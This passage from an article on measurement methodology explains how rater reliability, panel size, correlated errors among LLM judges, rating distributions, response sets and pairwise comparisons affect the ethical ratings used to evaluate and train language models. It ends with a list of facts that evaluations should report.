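where $r$ is the reliability of one rater and $R$ is the target for the panel. Ordinary people's reliability on broad moral questions is around 0.3. At that level, reaching 0.9 takes $(0.9 \times 0.7)/(0.3 \times 0.1) = 21$ raters.

| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.8 | Raters needed for 0.9 |
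|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 |

Panel size matters most when a decision depends on a single response. The best estimate of a response's true score is its observed score $X$ pulled towards the average of all responses, $\bar{X}$:

$$\hat{T} = \bar{X} + R(X - \bar{X})$$

Suppose responses average 4 on a 7-point scale and one gets a 7. The best estimate of its true score is 4.9 if the 7 came from one rater with a reliability of 0.3, and 6.7 if it is the average of 21 such raters. A developer who trains on the top-scoring responses, with one such rating each, should expect 70% of those responses' lead over the average to be rating error.

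Someone who only wants to compare two models' average scores should buy one rating for each of many responses rather than many ratings for each of a few. Suppose a developer can afford 2,100 ratings per model, and a single rating has a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.3. The standard error of the model's average is 0.058 with 21 ratings for each of 100 responses, but 0.022 with one rating for each of 2,100 responses. Adding raters per response reduces only the error from rater disagreement, while adding responses also reduces the error from differences between responses. The calculation assumes many different raters, because if one person rated all 2,100 responses, their harshness or leniency would affect every score.

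### The highest correlation to expect

Noise also limits how well a judge can appear to agree with people. If the errors in two measures are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect correlation between the true scores appears as $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. A developer who finds a correlation of 0.60 might reject the judge as mediocre, although the estimated correlation between the true scores is 0.60/0.63, or about 0.95. Adding human raters until their combined reliability is 0.9 would raise the maximum expected correlation to 0.85.

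Dividing by the ceiling is risky, however, and it is safer to collect better human ratings. If people and the judge both rate long answers as more careful than they are, the shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further. In small samples, the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human ratings that such a check needs. The method first measures how closely the judge agrees with other language models on all the texts, which requires no human ratings. It then draws 20 random subsets of the texts, and people rate the one on which this agreement is closest to its overall value. Across 15 datasets and four coefficients, the method cut the average error in the estimated agreement with people by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and it needed 32.5% fewer human ratings.

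The data included summaries and medical texts but no moral judgments. The method works only if a subset that represents how much models agree with one another also represents how much they agree with people. Models agree with people much less on dilemmas that divide people, but their agreement with one another may not fall by a similar amount.

### Errors that a panel shares

All these calculations treat raters' errors as independent. If each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two raters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of the panel's average is

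$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With $\rho$ at 0.7, five raters are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1.4.

Averaging ratings doesn't reduce a bias that every rater shares, and such a bias does more damage in training than noise does. Random errors favour no particular kind of answer, so they largely cancel over thousands of examples. But if every rater rates a response one point more harmful whenever it contains a swear word, swearing consistently lowers the reward and the model learns the bias.

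Sampling more votes from the same model adds little independent evidence. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled several votes from each judge on a benchmark of general answer quality. The errors in a judge's votes correlated with each other at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

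A formula assuming independent votes was typically off from the juries' actual accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, while one that allowed for correlation between votes was off by 0.8. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but this is weak evidence of correlation because majority voting shouldn't help a judge that is wrong more than half the time.

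Some shared biases are known in advance, so a developer can design against them. For example, the developer can show each pair of answers in both orders or reverse the scale in half the runs. Using a stronger judge is not enough. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers.

*EigenBench* (2025) has models judge one another against a written constitution. It estimates a "judge lens" for each model, separately from the model's own disposition. These estimates can reveal differences between judges, but detecting a distortion that all the judges share would require an outside comparison.

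### What an average hides

If half of a panel rates a response 1 and the other half rates it 7, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had rated it 4. The standard deviation is 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so publishing it with the average would let readers tell the two cases apart.

Two responses with similar average ratings can differ in how many people condemn them. Suppose half of raters give response X a 1 and half give it a 7, while nine in ten give response Y a 4 and the rest give it a 3. X averages 4.0 and Y averages 3.9, so a reward based on averages favours X. A developer who wants to avoid responses that many people condemn would choose Y.

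Keeping the full distribution of ratings leaves both options open, but it takes many raters. With eight ratings per response, the estimate of a true 50% share has a standard error of 18 percentage points. A system must also turn the distribution into a single action. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, do this with a cut-off, which they treat as a matter of policy. If 30% of raters call a comment toxic, a filter with a 25% cut-off hides it and a filter with a 50% cut-off shows it. The developer makes a value judgment either way, but other people can see and dispute a stated cut-off more easily than one implicit in an average.

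Another approach uses a statistical model to estimate how often each annotator is right, and gives accurate annotators more weight. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, did this with over 250,000 labels from nearly 700 people who had marked which moral foundations a text expressed. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time see a concern with loyalty in a tweet, and one who is right 95% of the time doesn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the tweet expresses loyalty is only 11%, although a majority vote would give it that label.

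Three language models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators by this method. They missed 19.4% of the moral content on average, compared with 52.7% for people, but raised more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%). These figures depend on the assumption that every text has one true label, which the method infers from the annotators' answers. That assumption is plausible when annotators judge whether a tweet expresses loyalty, but if they were judging right and wrong, the same calculation would count a minority's convictions as mistakes.

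Guerdan and colleagues question whether raters should have to pick one answer. Suppose 20% of people think a comment is clearly toxic, 20% think it clearly isn't, and 60% find both answers reasonable. If people in the last group choose "toxic" one time in ten when forced to pick, 26% of all answers are "toxic". A model judge with the same 20/20/60 split that instead chooses "toxic" nine times in ten when both answers are reasonable would answer "toxic" 74% of the time. The judge would appear to disagree with people about the comment, when the only difference is how often each picks "toxic" if both answers are reasonable.

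One alternative is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. The selected answers are called a response set. In a test of five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Toxicity and wrongness are different qualities, but they are similarly open to interpretation.

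Response sets are harder to use with longer scales. A 7-point scale has 127 possible sets, so asking for the lowest and highest acceptable ratings would be more practical. Raters can also select every rating to save effort. Response sets also don't resolve the most divided cases. If half the panel accepts only 1 or 2 and the other half accepts only 6 or 7, no rating is acceptable to everyone.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) applies a similar idea to testing. It found that of 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, 75% compared the models' judgments with a reference answer and only 15% checked whether verdicts were reasonable. It proposes accepting any verdict within a reasonable range, provided that the model justifies it adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Someone still has to choose how wide the range is, which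 is difficult because almost every model passes if it is wide and a narrow range becomes a reference answer again.

### Comparisons instead of ratings

Raters who compare responses don't have to decide what a 5 means, and their general harshness doesn't affect which of two responses they choose. But the gain in precision may be small. In *Rating or comparing?* (Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu, 2026), 36 people judged 58 videos of falling objects, some of which behaved in surprising ways. They rated how expected each outcome was, and also chose the more expected outcome from pairs. The two methods were about equally reliable, and their results were strongly correlated. Comparisons separated the surprising videos from the normal ones only slightly better.

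Moral ratings probably have more to gain from comparisons, because people's idea of "extremely wrong" shifts so much with the cases they have in mind. But comparing every pair of 58 items takes 1,653 choices. A rater who must choose will also name a winner even if both responses are terrible or the two are incomparable, so developers who use comparisons should collect some ratings of whether each response is acceptable.

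### Separate scores for separate concerns

Scoring harm, dishonesty and disloyalty separately keeps information that a single number loses, but it multiplies the number of ratings needed. Five concerns with 21 raters each take 105 ratings per response. Training still needs a single reward, so the developer has to choose how to weight the scores.

Combining votes on each part can even produce a contradiction. Snoswell and colleagues raise this kind of inconsistency as an objection to aggregating a population's moral judgments. Suppose three raters agree that an answer is wrong only if it both misled the user and harmed them:

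| | Misled the user? | Harmed the user? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments about the parts of a case can conflict with its overall verdict, even when every rater is consistent. A developer who collects both kinds of judgment has to decide in advance which one to base the reward on.

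Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, propose scoring moral reasoning on five dimensions instead of checking whether the model's verdict matches people's verdicts. The model lists the morally relevant features of a case, gives them weights that add up to 100, explains why each one matters, combines the reasons into a conclusion, and says what else it would need to know. People compare two answers and choose the better one on each dimension, and a separate Bradley-Terry model for each dimension turns their choices into scores.

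On 12 published cases, none of six models did significantly worse than the human answers on any dimension. GPT-4o scored 0.33 higher than the human answers on identifying relevant features, which means assessors chose its answer about 58% of the time. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases with the relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones. On these, three models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts, and assessors chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer only about 41% of the time. None did significantly worse at drawing a conclusion, so a test of verdicts alone could not have located the weakness. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

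The five scores still depend on human raters. On average, 72% to 73% of assessors chose the more popular answer in a comparison. With eight to twelve assessors per comparison, random choices alone would give 61% to 64%. The researchers picked the best of several human answers, so those answers don't represent typical people. The scores also aren't independent, because a model that misses a feature in the first step is likely to lose marks in later steps.

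Scoring the reasoning doesn't settle what to do, either. Two equally well-argued answers can recommend opposite actions, such as reporting a user's crime or keeping quiet, and an AI agent has to choose one.

### What to report

Published benchmark scores routinely lack the prompts, the model settings and the identity of the evaluator, according to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation. For ethical ratings, a short list of facts would let readers judge the reliability for themselves:

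| Fact to report | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The exact question, scale labels and prompt | Whether raters judged wrongness, permissibility or blame |
| Who the raters were, or the judge's version and settings | Whose standards the score reflects, and whether a later score is comparable |
| How the researchers chose the items, and how many ratings each one got | Whether high agreement comes from easy cases |
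| A named reliability coefficient for one rater and for the panel, with results from repeated ratings | How much of a difference between scores is noise |
| The distribution of ratings | Whether a 4 means neutral or divided |
| The judge's agreement with people on the same kind of material, and the people's own reliability | How close the judge is to the highest agreement possible |
| How the researchers counted refusals, ties and unreadable answers | Whether the software created part of the result |

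An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why the last fact matters. They had pairs of judges debate before giving a final verdict. When the weakest judge debated a much stronger one, the final verdicts were up to 31.7 percentage points more accurate than their first-round verdicts. But the software had recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and hadn't saved the judges' raw responses, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.
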